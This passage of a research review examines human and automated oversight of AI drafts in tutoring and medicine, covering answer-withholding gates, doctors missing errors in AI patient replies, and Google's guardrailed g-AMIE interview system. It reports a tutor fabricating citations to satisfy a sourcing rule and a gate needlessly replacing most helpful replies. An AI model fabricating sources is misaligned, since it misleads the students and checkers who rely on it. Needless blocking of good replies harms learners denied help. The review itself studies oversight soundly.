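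The fallback also depends on who started the exchange. A pupil who asked for help gets a prepared reply or a referral to the teacher. If the AI was about to offer unrequested help, it stays silent and the group never notices the hold. An unnecessary hold does much less harm in the second case. The function check holds uncertain drafts in both cases, but a stricter standard for unrequested offers than for answers might be better.

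Ul Haq has not built or tested the full system. Before any classroom use, he requires tests on replies labelled by people to measure how often the judge accepts bad replies and rejects good ones. Nobody has measured how much work the specifications would create for teachers.

Eedi's trial suggests that some decisions will be hard to write down as rules. LearnLM's instructions already required it to let pupils go if they asked, and allowed it to "dig deeper" after a correct answer in case the pupil had guessed. Both rules are sensible, but tutors still made about 410 edits for pacing, because somebody had to judge whether a particular pupil was guessing or bored.

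### What an automated gate replaced

Kadir (2026), in *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors*, built and tested a gate meant to stop a maths tutor from giving away an answer or a decisive step too soon. Each reply comes under one of five rules, which range from asking the pupil for the next step to giving a full worked answer. A full answer requires permission for that particular problem from an instructor's record, an accessibility plan or the platform's policy. In 100 tests of these permissions, the gate accepted all 60 requests with a valid record and rejected all 40 without one.

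A program checks each draft for content such as the final answer or a key calculation. In some versions, a language model also reads the conversation. If a check fails, the pupil gets a fixed fallback message for that rule, such as a general request to explain the next step. Kadir ran 599 replies from Gemini 3.5 through two versions of the gate, a strict one and a hybrid that combined the program with the language model. Three Gemini models, one of them also from the 3.5 generation, rated the results without being told which version they came from. In the table, a flag means that at least two of the three rated a reply as giving too much away.

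| | Replies replaced | Replies flagged | Helpfulness (1 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5, no gate | 0 | 181 | 1.92 |
| Gemini 3.5, strict gate | 581 | 0 | 1.30 |
| Gemini 3.5, hybrid gate | 505 | 14 | 1.38 |
| Gemini 2.5, no gate | 0 | 19 | 1.90 |

The strict gate released only 18 of the 599 replies and replaced the other 581. The judges had originally flagged 181, so at least 400 of the replacements, or 69%, were needless by their standard. If a reply counts as faulty when even one judge objected, the minimum falls to 189, or about a third. The language model in the hybrid gate added almost nothing. The program alone replaced 503 replies and left 11 flagged ones.

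The last row is the most useful for anyone designing a tutor. Gemini 2.5 with a tutoring prompt did nearly as well as the hybrid gate on flags, with hardly any loss of helpfulness. Kadir both removed the gate and changed the drafting model, so the comparison isn't controlled. But it suggests that a service should try to improve its drafts before adding stricter holds.

Human ratings are less favourable to the gate. Three people compared replies from 120 matched pairs of conversations without knowing which had been through it. A majority thought too much had been given away in 32 of 117 cases (27%) before the gate and 16 of 119 (13%) after it. But all three also found the released replies less helpful, by 0.5 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. The raters often disagreed, and Kadir added this analysis after the planned ones and treats it as exploratory.

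The panel of AI judges had flagged only about 5 of the 48 cases that most human raters considered failures, so the zero for the strict gate in the table does not show that nothing leaked. Kadir revised the checking program's rules until it classified all 200 cases in one test set correctly, but it then missed every faulty reply in a new set. A teacher asked to approve such rules should want results on cases their designers had not seen.

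Kadir did not measure whether pupils learned more, and says the study doesn't show that withholding answers helps them. The gate could enforce its rules perfectly and still leave a stuck pupil with a prompt too vague to help.

### Counting needless revisions

Pisan (2026), in *Teaching a Large Language Model Tutor to Withhold the Answer*, treats this as a fault to measure and fix. The tutor serves two university programming courses and offers eight levels of help, from encouragement to a full solution. Only the instructor can unlock the top level. For each message, an ordinary program sets the highest level allowed, based on the student's record. A second language model checks risky replies. If a reply gives too much help, the tutor normally has to revise it, because Pisan thinks students who meet too many refusals will go back to an unrestricted chatbot.

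Before release, the tutor had to meet a limit on needless holds as well as limits on leaks. The checker was allowed to flag at most 5% of replies to honest requests for revision, and could not block any. It flagged 43% in the first test and 0% after several rounds of changes.

The rules caused most of the needless revisions. The program gave confident students very little help so that they would work things out themselves, but this meant a student with a bug in her code couldn't get a useful hint. Another rule required the tutor to support every claim about the course with course material. When the tutor found nothing relevant, it made up a citation, and the checker correctly rejected it. Pisan found the invented citations only after making the checker record a reason for each revision. Counting holds alone might have led to a more lenient checker, which would have let the citations through.

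Each run of the test used only about two dozen messages from scripted students. Even if all of them had been honest requests, a result of 0% would be compatible with a true rate of nearly 12%. The checking models also made mistakes. In the first run, about half the apparent cases of too much help were false alarms, because the model auditing the replies had not seen the sources the tutor had used. Pisan plans to study whether the tutor helps real students learn.

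### When a pupil discloses a risk

A tutor who approves every message also reads what pupils write. If a pupil in a supervised Eedi chat mentioned being hurt at home, a qualified teacher would probably see it within a minute or two. When a teacher has approved only the rules, there may be no adult reading the conversation, so software has to flag the message to a person.

In Ul Haq's design, the first check handles this before the tutoring model receives the text. If the system can identify the author, it sends that pupil a fixed acknowledgement in a private channel and alerts the teacher. If the words appear in the group's shared workspace, the system alerts the teacher but does not reply to the group or guess who wrote them. A reply could expose the pupil to classmates, and the author might have been writing about somebody else. The school's monitoring of shared entries runs separately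 from the AI tutor, so it continues when the tutor is inactive.

A fixed acknowledgement means a language model doesn't have to improvise a reply to a frightened child. Simply blocking the text, as Oak's moderation does with risky lesson plans, would be wrong here because an adult needs to see it.

The threshold for an alert should be very low, because a missed disclosure could leave a child in danger, while a false alarm takes up only a minute or so of a teacher's time. But teachers may start to skim alerts if nearly all of them are about jokes or lines from stories, so a school would need to track how many are real.

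The school would also have to work out the details of the handoff. The alert should go to a named person, along with the conversation so far. For a shared entry, the alert should also list the pupils in the group without suggesting which of them wrote it. Somebody has to be on duty whenever pupils can use the system. If a pupil writes at nine in the evening and a teacher doesn't read the alert until the next morning, the acknowledgement could make the pupil think help is already on its way.

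## Doctors approving AI-drafted replies to patients

Patients who write to a clinic usually expect to wait for an answer, so a doctor can approve each reply without the time pressure of a live tutoring chat. Nearly 90% of health systems in the United States have a patient portal, a secure website where patients can ask about symptoms, medicines and test results. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) report in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* that messages rose by 157% during the pandemic and have stayed high, and that clinicians often answer them outside working hours. Several large health systems now use a language model to draft replies.

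### From message to reply

*Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* (Garcia, Ma and colleagues, 2024) describes how this worked at Stanford in the summer of 2023. When a message arrived, Stanford sent it to Epic, the company that makes its medical records system. One language model classified the message as general, results, medications or paperwork. A second, GPT-4, then drafted a reply using instructions for that category, details such as the patient's age and allergies, and the last clinic note. The clinician saw the message and the draft, and chose either to start a blank reply or to start with the draft, which she could edit before sending.

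A clinician reviews every draft and, if she discards it, writes the reply herself. This fallback is unusually good, so a needless hold harms the patient very little, though the clinician loses the time she spent reading the draft.

*AI-generated draft replies to patient messages* (Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues, 2025) reports that clinicians at the University Medical Center Groningen in the Netherlands have to review a draft before they can send it. As with the approval button for school grades, software can require this extra step but cannot make anyone read the text. BMJ Future Health (2026) notes that American and European regulators and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians approve AI outputs, but it calls the idea that busy clinicians will reliably catch the errors a "fragile assumption".

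### Biro's experiment

Biro and colleagues tested that assumption in an experiment published in *npj Digital Medicine* in 2025. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises the design. Twenty primary care doctors from 13 clinics in the Baltimore and Washington area each received 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies, which they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors, which Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes:

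- One had a typo in the name of a medicine.
- One gave outdated guidance on COVID-19 vaccination.
- One failed to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot.
- One treated diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug. The patient was a child.

Between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to fix each error, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Only five noticed the problem with the diabetic child. One doctor corrected all four drafts, and the other 19 each sent at least one faulty reply.

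Twenty doctors each received four faulty drafts, giving them 80 chances in total to catch an error. On average, they missed 66.6% of the errors and caught about one in three. If the 80 reviews were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would be roughly 23% to 44%. The real uncertainty is larger because the same 20 doctors made all the decisions and four errors cannot represent every kind of mistake.

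The type of error made surprisingly little difference to how many doctors caught it. At most seven doctors caught any one of the four errors, even though a typo is visible in the text and noticing a missed emergency requires thinking of something that isn't there. With so few doctors, though, a moderate difference between types could easily have gone undetected.

For each faulty draft, seven to nine doctors (35% to 45%) sent it without edits, so at least four others must have edited the draft and still left the error in. A hospital that treated edits as proof of careful review would have counted those doctors as careful reviewers.

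Afterward, 15 of the 20 doctors said the drafts were safe to use, and 18 said they trusted them. But 19 had sent a faulty draft, including at least 14 of the 15 who called the drafts safe. The doctors' confidence was therefore almost useless as a sign of whether they had caught the errors. Raj Ratwani, one of Biro's co-authors, says in Healthcare Innovation's *Merging AI Risk Management Into Patient Safety Reporting* that doctors miss such errors 75% of the time. That figure matches the case of the diabetic child but is slightly higher than the average.

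A review checkpoint is much less effective when reviewers catch only a third of the faulty drafts they see. With Biro's doctors as reviewers, the hypothetical service with 1,000 drafts a day and a loose screen would send out about 29 of its 40 faulty drafts, instead of 17.6.

### From a simulation to a clinic

Four of the 18 drafts in the experiment (22%) were faulty. If faults are rarer in practice, research on the low-prevalence effect suggests that doctors will miss a larger share of them. The American health research agency AHRQ gives a similar warning about highly reliable AI systems. Biro's team thought the doctors' vigilance might already have slipped during the experiment, because most of the drafts were fine.

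Faults may not have been much rarer in the clinics of the time. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) ran an automated checker on 1,570 real Stanford drafts from late 2024 and early 2025. It flagged errors in 307 of them, about 20%, but many were problems such as a lack of empathy or the wrong name in the greeting, and the checker made many mistakes. Dangerous errors were probably less common. In a simulation by Shan Chen's team, included in Hu and colleagues' review, about 7% of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 invented messages from cancer patients posed a risk of severe harm or death. Newer models should bring both figures down.

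Other differences could raise or lower the catch rate. Biro's patients were fictitious, so a doctor lost nothing by approving a bad reply and had never met the child. In a real clinic, she may know the family, and she is responsible for what happens. She may also be answering her fortieth message of the evening. The experiment can't show which of these differences matters most, but it does show that practising doctors can read a reply that misses an emergency and approve it, even in a session of only 18 messages.

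Reviewers seem to catch a much larger share of errors in some other medical texts. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts clinical notes, cites research in which human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, a draft described a splint and a dressing that the patient never received, and five of six doctors removed the claim, while the least experienced left it in.

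One invented splint is a tiny sample, but the gap has a plausible explanation. A doctor who checks a note can compare it with what someone said or did. The reply to the diabetic child's family left out a diagnosis, and the doctor could notice the omission only by working through the symptoms herself. The speech-recognition errors were also very common, which makes it easier for doctors to keep looking for them.

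### How often clinicians use the drafts

Clinicians in real clinics mostly ignore AI drafts, which is odd given how readily Biro's doctors accepted them. In the five-week Stanford pilot, 162 clinicians sent 12,844 replies, and 9,621 of the messages had a draft. The average clinician used a draft for 20% of the replies where one was available. The share across all such replies was lower, about 14%, because clinicians who answered few messages tended to use drafts more.

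Garcia and colleagues found no significant change in the time clinicians spent on replies, which averaged 260 seconds before the pilot and 268 during it. Clinicians used so few of the drafts that a large saving was hardly possible. If each draft they used had saved a full minute, the average reply would have been 12 seconds faster, and spending 15 seconds on each unused draft would have cancelled that saving.

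Among the 73 clinicians who answered surveys before and after, a score for mental workload fell from 61 to 47 out of 100, and work exhaustion also fell. The study had no comparison group, and clinicians who liked the tool may have been more willing to fill in the second survey. Still, starting from a rough draft may well be less tiring than starting from nothing, even if it takes just as long.

Later studies have mostly confirmed that use of the drafts is low. In Hu and colleagues' review, one live trial had a 12% usage rate, and in another, use rose from 17.5% to 35.8% after nurses joined. Clinicians in the second trial sent only 2.6% of drafts with minimal or no edits. At the University of California San Diego, access to drafts increased reading time, left reply time unchanged and made replies longer. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies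 of AI drafts and finds low adoption in live pilots, edits to nearly every draft and inconsistent time savings.

The most encouraging figures on time come from New York University (NYU). *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 healthcare staff from October 2023 to August 2024. They used 19.4% of drafts, and use rose from 12% to 20% as the hospital improved its instructions to the model. NYU Tandon's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings* reports a median response time of 331 seconds with a draft and 355 without, or 7% less. Staff chose when to use a draft, so they may have used drafts for easier messages, and the drafts themselves may have saved less than 24 seconds.

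The system also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered. If 1,000 messages arrive and staff answer 200, starting 39 of those replies from a draft, they save about 16 minutes at 24 seconds each. Spending just one second on each of the other 961 drafts would cancel that saving, and reading a draft properly takes far longer. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* quotes the researchers' estimate that reading a draft as well as the patient's message takes 135% longer than reading the message alone. The researchers suggest drafting replies only where staff are likely to use them.

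### When editing takes longer than writing

A draft saves a doctor time if reading it takes less time than writing the part she keeps would have. Groningen's records allow a rough test, because Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues measured reading and writing separately for 919 replies by 100 clinicians. Those who started with a blank reply took a median of 34 seconds before they began writing and 88 seconds to write. Those who kept a reasonable amount of the draft took 53 and 74 seconds. They spent 19 more seconds reading and 14 fewer writing, so the total time was about the same, but their replies were longer, with a median of 54 words instead of 34.

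Clinicians at Groningen started with the draft 58% of the time, far more often than those at Stanford or NYU. But in more than half of those cases, the final reply matched less than 10% of the draft. Clinicians actually used the draft only 25% of the time.

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment at an Indian eye hospital that more clearly separates the effort of editing from the effort of reading. Nine eye surgeons answered 144 common questions about cataract surgery. Each question got one answer written from scratch, one edited from a GPT-4o draft, and one made by telling the model what to change. The table compares the first two methods with the hospital figures.

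| | Blank reply | Starting from a draft |
|---|---|---|
| NYU Tandon (median) | 355 seconds | 331 seconds |
| Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues (median) | 157 seconds | 153 seconds with at least a 10% match to the draft, 171 seconds with less |
| Sharma and colleagues (average) | 52 seconds | 50 seconds if edited, about 21 seconds if not |

The surgeons left 110 of the 144 drafts (76%) unedited, which saved them time. Editing a draft was no faster than writing the answer themselves.

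Some of the unedited drafts were fine, but others contained advice the surgeons would not have given. One surgeon would have told patients to wait two weeks before washing their hair, but left one week in the draft because it was "not completely wrong". A patient could reasonably think the surgeon had chosen that number.

Yet the drafts also improved the answers. Other surgeons, who did not know how each answer was written, rated the draft-based answers as more accurate and more complete than the handwritten ones. They rated 14 handwritten answers as harmful, compared with 7 edited drafts. Because hurried doctors also write bad replies, a hospital that judges a review checkpoint only by the errors that get through could reject a system that makes patients safer.

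Even a very good draft may not save time if the doctor checks it properly, so doctors who save more time may be checking less. In *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three doctors reviewed 24 AI-drafted reports on whether patients were following their treatment. They changed only about 8% of the content but did not feel they had saved time, because they were responsible for the report and had to verify all of it.

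### The Dartmouth study

Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reported that doctors may spend longer editing drafts than writing replies themselves, based on a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and clinicians. The study, *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026), did not time any doctors or send any drafts to real patients. It used 144,000 of the conversations to train models and tested the drafts on about 700 other examples.

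The researchers used software to estimate how much editing the AI's drafts would need. It looked for each sentence of a clinician's own reply in the AI's draft. Anything missing from the draft counted as text the clinician would have to add, and anything extra counted as text to delete. The researchers combined the two into a score between 0 and 1. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, scored 0.26, which the researchers interpret as a 26% reduction in editing. On average, about a fifth of its draft matched the clinician's reply, and the draft covered 43% of what the clinician had written.

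This result looks less damning beside a comparison between clinicians. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as the draft for another, it scored 0.24. The score measures how close a draft is to what a particular doctor would have written, and she might happily send a very different reply, so 0.24 doesn't mean that three-quarters of a competent colleague's reply needs changing. The surgeons in India accepted most of their drafts, and Wikipedia's translators probably made many of their edits as a matter of taste. The score also gives deleting a sentence the same weight as writing one, though deleting is easier.

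The study is more convincing in showing that the drafts leave out questions. Clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies and about medication in 30%. Without special instructions or training, the models asked about them in 2% and 5% of replies. They offered a medical assessment in 89% of replies, compared with the clinicians' 34%. In Dartmouth's example, a 32-year-old woman taking medicine for acid reflux was worried about constant nausea. The draft said the medicine might require some changes to her diet. The doctor replaced this with a question about whether she could be pregnant.

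When editing meant starting again, the time spent reading the draft was wasted. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author of the study, says that changing 75% of a message may take longer than writing it. He guesses that doctors need to edit less than 30% of a message for drafts to bring a substantial benefit. He also says colleagues report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The researchers plan to measure real editing time next.

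Better drafts may be possible. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians compared Epic's drafts for 51 messages with drafts from two systems that a hospital ran itself. They rated the hospital's drafts higher, especially for completeness and empathy, and thought those drafts would need less editing. Seegmiller and colleagues trained a small model on examples of good replies, after which 29% of its replies included questions about symptoms.

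### Low use and uncritical use

Clinicians ignore about four in five drafts, yet the doctors in Biro's study approved two-thirds of the faulty drafts they reviewed. Both findings can be true because a clinician makes two decisions. She first glances at the draft to decide whether it is close enough to be worth using. If it is, she checks it, but by then she already thinks it is roughly right. Biro asked the doctors to review and edit the drafts, so the study mostly measured the second decision.

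The first decision removes many faults. Chen and colleagues' checker found 0.27 errors per draft among the 132 drafts that Stanford clinicians used, and 0.69 among the 1,438 they did not. The used drafts had far fewer obvious faults, such as an incomplete answer or another patient's data. Subtle omissions, such as failing to send a patient for urgent care, made up a slightly larger share. These differences were about one percentage point or less, or one or two errors at most, so they only hint that clinicians reject drafts that look wrong and trust the rest.

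Low use can therefore hide a poor catch rate. Suppose that 70 of 1,000 drafts could do severe harm, as in Shan Chen's simulation, and that doctors miss two-thirds of the dangerous drafts they work from. If they used every draft, about 47 dangerous replies would reach patients. If they used only a fifth, about 9 would reach patients if doctors chose drafts at random, and about 4 if they avoided faulty ones as well as Stanford's clinicians seem to. A hospital that encouraged staff to use more drafts, perhaps to justify the cost of the software, would lose much of this protection unless the drafts or the checking also improved.

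Averages also hide differences between people. In Stanford's primary care clinics, pharmacists used 44% of drafts and doctors 15%. In Groningen, neurologists started from the draft for 95% of their replies and cancer specialists for 21%. A department with a low average could still include a few people who send nearly every draft. In *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, a survey about AI-drafted clinical documents, clinicians reported checking about 70% of the content on average, and those who trusted the tools more checked less.

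### Attempts to improve the checking

Chen and colleagues' checker comes closest to a tested remedy. It uses a language model to check the draft for errors, drawing on up to five similar past messages and clinicians' replies to them, and classifies any error it finds as one of 59 types. For comparison, a doctor independently labelled 100 drafts. The checker found 58% of the errors she identified, compared with 29% without the past replies. Of the errors it reported, 44% matched hers, up from 23%.

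If the checker caught 58% of faults and a doctor independently caught a third of the rest, together they would catch about 72%. That would be a large improvement, but it assumes that doctors act on every correct warning. More than half of the warnings would be false, and doctors may learn to dismiss them. The checker was weakest on violations of local clinic procedures, which are sometimes unwritten. No doctor saw its warnings while answering patients, so the study doesn't show whether they would help.

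Sharma and colleagues tested a different way of editing, in which surgeons gave the model instructions and it highlighted its additions in green and deletions in red. Surgeons edited more of the drafts this way (35% compared with 24%), and other surgeons rated the answers as slightly less harmful. But an edited answer took 85 seconds, compared with 52 seconds for writing one. The colours also showed only what the model had changed after an instruction, so they could not help a surgeon find a doubtful claim in the original draft.

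Nobody seems to have tested whether doctors catch more errors in patient replies when the software highlights doubtful claims or shows its sources. Sources might help doctors spot outdated vaccine guidance, but they would help less in the case of the diabetic child, where the draft's advice about stomach bugs could have been accurate.

Planting test errors also seems to be untested in this setting. In the documentation survey, clinicians who had seen the tools make errors checked more thoroughly, which is some reason to think regular tests would help. A hospital would need a second barrier after the doctor's approval to stop any planted error she missed from reaching the patient. The tests would at least let the hospital measure how often its own staff catch planted errors.

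Seegmiller and colleagues suggest giving doctors prompts instead of draft replies when clinicians disagree about what to say. For the woman with nausea, the system might suggest asking about other symptoms. The doctor would then have to write the reply herself. That would use up most of the time a draft is supposed to save, but there would be no plausible wrong answer for her to approve.

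## Medical interviews whose advice waits for a physician

Google's g-AMIE starts earlier than AI-drafted portal replies, which respond to a message the patient has already written. It interviews the patient about symptoms, medicines and family history much as a doctor would, but it is not allowed to tell the patient what is wrong or what to do about it. A physician decides that later, using a note and a draft message from the system. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the design and tests it with actors playing patients.

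g-AMIE is a guardrailed version of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), Google's research system for diagnostic conversations. Diagnosing and treating individual patients is regulated work for which a licensed professional has to answer, so the researchers require g-AMIE to hold every diagnosis and recommendation until a physician approves it. This means that correct advice is held too, whereas most automated screens hold a draft because something in it looks wrong.

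### How g-AMIE keeps advice out of the conversation

Content counts as individualised medical advice if it gives a diagnosis based on the patient's symptoms, history or test results, or a recommendation tailored to the patient, such as a medicine, test, referral or change of diet.

A dialogue agent, built on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash model, runs the interview in three phases. It first takes a general history. It then draws up a differential diagnosis, a list of conditions that could explain the symptoms, and asks questions to tell them apart. The patient never sees this list. Finally, the agent summarises the patient's answers, asks for corrections and explains that a physician will review the conversation.

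The dialogue agent has instructions not to give advice, but worried patients often ask for it, and a model trained to be helpful may give it. A separate guardrail agent therefore checks each reply before the patient sees it. If it finds advice, it rewrites the reply, making at most three attempts so that the conversation doesn't stall.

This agent's task is easier than most screening because it only has to recognise a diagnosis, not judge whether it is right. But the boundary is still blurred. Three medical students labelled 1,309 turns from 100 earlier AMIE conversations and agreed about 80% of the time. The researchers took their final labels from the two students who agreed most, and the model matched those labels for 96% of turns. At about 13 turns per conversation, a 4% error rate would mean at least one mistake in roughly 40% of conversations, if the mistakes were independent. Many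 of these would be needless rewrites, which would barely affect the patient. Leaked advice should also be rarer than this suggests, because the dialogue agent is already meant to avoid giving advice.

### What the physician reviews

After the interview, a third agent writes a note in SOAP format, a medical standard with four parts: what the patient reports (subjective), measurements such as temperature (objective), possible diagnoses (assessment), and next steps (plan). The agent then turns the note into a plain message to the patient.

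The physician sees all this on a screen called the clinician cockpit, which the researchers designed with ten outpatient doctors. The full transcript is on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. She can use the transcript to check the note against what the patient said. She can edit the note and the message, but not the transcript. She then either sends the message or replaces it with a request for a follow-up consultation.

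In one scenario, an actor played a 47-year-old woman with burning stomach pain. When g-AMIE asked whether it had missed anything, she mentioned that her vomit had looked like coffee grounds, a possible sign of stomach bleeding. She asked whether she might have cancer, and g-AMIE said it couldn't discuss specific possibilities and that a doctor would review her case. Its draft message named a stomach ulcer as a possible cause and recommended an urgent endoscopy, in which a doctor examines the stomach with a camera on a thin tube.

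The overseeing physician made a valuable edit, adding a warning to go straight to hospital if the vomiting returned or the patient developed signs such as severe pain. But the physician missed that the message's list of things to avoid, which covered spicy and greasy food, large meals and alcohol, left out ibuprofen. Ibuprofen can cause ulcers, and the patient had said she took it for headaches.

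### The trial with 60 scenarios

Actors played each of 60 scenarios three times, once with g-AMIE, once with a primary care doctor who had recently qualified for independent practice, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. The clinicians had to follow the same rule against giving advice and write the same kind of note and message. Twenty primary care doctors with more experience acted as overseers, without knowing who had done each interview. Independent doctors then rated the results.

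| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews that withheld advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| Interviews that definitely gave advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| Most likely diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Messages that overseers accepted, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |

The first two rows don't add up to 100% because raters were unsure about some interviews. In one borderline case, g-AMIE told a patient that a more detailed log of blood pressure readings would be helpful. One of the doctors, by contrast, told a pregnant patient with epilepsy that he or she would order blood tests, before any overseer had agreed to the plan. Stutz and Harris (2025) caution in *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE* that only one person rated each interview, so a difference of one or two means little.

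The doctors probably scored lower because medical schools teach them to link each question to a possible diagnosis, and because in their own practices they can tell patients what they think whenever they see fit. g-AMIE also asked about 64% of the warning signs that examiners had listed for each scenario, compared with 40% and 52% for the two groups of clinicians.

Reviewing a g-AMIE case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation. If each of the four cases that overseers sent for follow-up needed a full consultation, the saving would fall to about a third. Physicians could still handle about 50% more patients, compared with a 16% gain for tutors who approved every LearnLM message. The time savings are rough estimates because the consultation times came from an earlier study.

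In interviews, overseers said that editing also took a lot of mental effort, partly because g-AMIE's notes were long and partly because the overseers were writing for the patient, other clinicians and the billing department at once.

### Edits that made the diagnosis worse

The overseers' edits improved the quality of g-AMIE's diagnosis in 4 of 60 scenarios (6.7%), lowered it in 13 (21.7%) and made no difference in 43. If edits were as likely to help as to harm, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 4 would happen by chance about 5% of the time. The results are therefore strong evidence that editing rarely helped and moderate evidence that it did net harm.

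The independent doctors also judged only half of the overseers' decisions on g-AMIE's cases appropriate. In 43.3% of cases, they thought the overseer had not edited the message appropriately. The 93.3% acceptance rate is therefore much better evidence that overseers were willing to send the messages than that the messages were fit to send.

These overseers sometimes did harm by changing something that was right, whereas the doctors in Biro's experiment with portal replies did harm by leaving errors in. A catch rate doesn't count these harmful changes. The usual argument for a review checkpoint assumes that a reviewer can at worst waste time, and this result is good evidence against that assumption.

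Some of the harm may come from edits made for brevity. Overseers often shortened g-AMIE's notes, for example by deleting its reasons for the diagnosis. A busy colleague might welcome the shorter note, but a rater looking for a complete diagnosis might mark it down. Raters also disagree with one another, so one doctor may approve of an edit that another considers a mistake.

Another explanation is that the drafts were better than what the reviewers would have produced themselves. Edits improved 12 of the primary care doctors' 60 diagnoses and 10 of those by nurse practitioners and physician assistants, which had more room for improvement. Vedadi and colleagues point out that this could partly be regression toward the mean, the tendency for unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. But it also fits Green's objection that it is odd to ask officials to correct an algorithm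 that predicts better than they do. A reviewer who replaces a strong diagnosis with her own judgment will, on average, bring it closer to the quality of her own work.

The overseers' edits tended to improve recommendations about follow-up but worsen g-AMIE's choice of tests. The overseers also consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up, according to the researchers' reading of the edits. One untested option is for a hospital to let physicians add follow-up and emergency advice freely, but ask for a reason before they delete a diagnosis or a test. That would also discourage edits that only shorten the note, and so reduce the most tiring part of the review.

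Harmful edits also change the earlier rule, under which a hold pays when the chance of a fault, p, is above h/(cL). Let s be the chance that the reviewer spoils a good draft, and M the loss when she does. A hold now pays only when the faults she catches are worth more than the hold and the damage together:

pcL > h + (1 − p)sM, which rearranges to p > (h + sM)/(cL + sM).

With L = 100, h = 2 and c = 0.7, the threshold is 2.9% if she never spoils a draft. If she spoils 5% of good drafts, the threshold rises to 9.3% when a spoiled draft does as much harm as a released fault, and to 6.2% when it does half as much. Even a small rate of harmful edits can therefore matter more than the reviewer's time, because most drafts are good and she could spoil any of them.

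The trial can't supply a value for sM because the diagnosis scores don't count benefits such as an added warning about a stomach bleed. One such warning could easily matter more than several slightly shortened lists of diagnoses. The law may also require a physician's approval whether or not her edits help, which is a reason to keep the approval but not to invite her to rewrite every time.

The setting may have made the overseers look worse than they are. They had no training in this kind of review, did not know what sort of clinic they were meant to be in, and could not ask the patient questions. Several wanted to be able to phone the patient, order a test or call an ambulance. Vedadi and colleagues expect that training and familiarity would improve the results, which seems likely. Actors presenting 60 constructed cases are also a poor substitute for real patients, and because the actors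 were not ill, waiting for the answer could not harm them.

### Mo: the doctor reads after the patient

Alan, a health insurer based in Paris, has let members chat with doctors in its app since 2020. In 2024 it added a chatbot called Mo, which gives medical advice immediately instead of holding it for a physician. *Conversational Medical AI* (Lizée, Beaucoté and colleagues, 2024) reports on three weeks of real use.

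A doctor has to rate each message within 15 minutes of Mo sending it. She can stop Mo at any time, after which it never resumes that conversation. She can also hide a message, but then she has to take over the chat. At the end, she reads the whole conversation and writes to the patient to confirm Mo's advice or add to it.

Doctors rated 45 of Mo's 1,265 messages as poor and hid 3. They found potentially dangerous inaccuracies in one of the 298 completed conversations, though they considered no conversation dangerous overall. The researchers report that the hidden messages did no harm. But the doctors who supervised the chats also gave these ratings, so a message with an error that the doctor missed would count as good. Even if they noticed every dangerous inaccuracy, one in 298 is compatible with a true rate of nearly 2%.

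Mo typically replied in 0.2 minutes and patients in 1.1, and a conversation had about four messages from Mo. At that pace the whole exchange takes about five minutes, so a patient could finish it ten minutes before the fifteen-minute deadline for rating the first message. Doctors may often have been faster, but the rule doesn't require it. Hiding a message therefore mainly corrects the patient's impression, and the doctor's closing message provides most of the protection. If Mo wrongly told somebody to take a second dose of a medicine, they could take it before the doctor hid the message or sent the closing one.

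The takeover rule may also discourage doctors from hiding messages, because a doctor who hides one must take over the rest of the conversation, while rating it poor takes one tap. This might partly explain why doctors rated 45 messages poor but hid only 3, though many of the poor messages were probably just unclear and safe to leave.

Patients seemed to like the speed. The researchers offered Mo to a random half of eligible patients, and 81% of those who responded accepted. Satisfaction averaged 4.58 out of 5 in conversations with Mo and 4.42 in those with doctors alone, where the typical reply took 4.8 minutes. Only a fifth of patients gave ratings, and fewer did so in the Mo group, so this small difference could reflect who chose to answer.

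Mo passed 41% of conversations straight to people because of topics like insurance and paperwork or signs of mental distress. Alan therefore also holds back a whole category, but it selects that category by topic before the conversation starts and lets Mo answer freely on the rest. It isn't clear how much time Mo saves the doctors, since they still read every message, and the researchers leave the doctors' workload to later studies.

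### A physician watching every chat

In 2025, a Boston clinic tested AMIE on real patients under stricter supervision. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes 100 patients who chatted with AMIE up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This version did not have g-AMIE's rule against advice, and at the end of the chat it listed possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with the doctor.

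A physician watched each chat live through a video call and screen sharing, with her own camera off. She had to stop the chat if she saw an immediate risk of harm to someone, serious distress caused by the AI, or a potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to end the session. Afterward, she spoke to the patient and corrected any errors.

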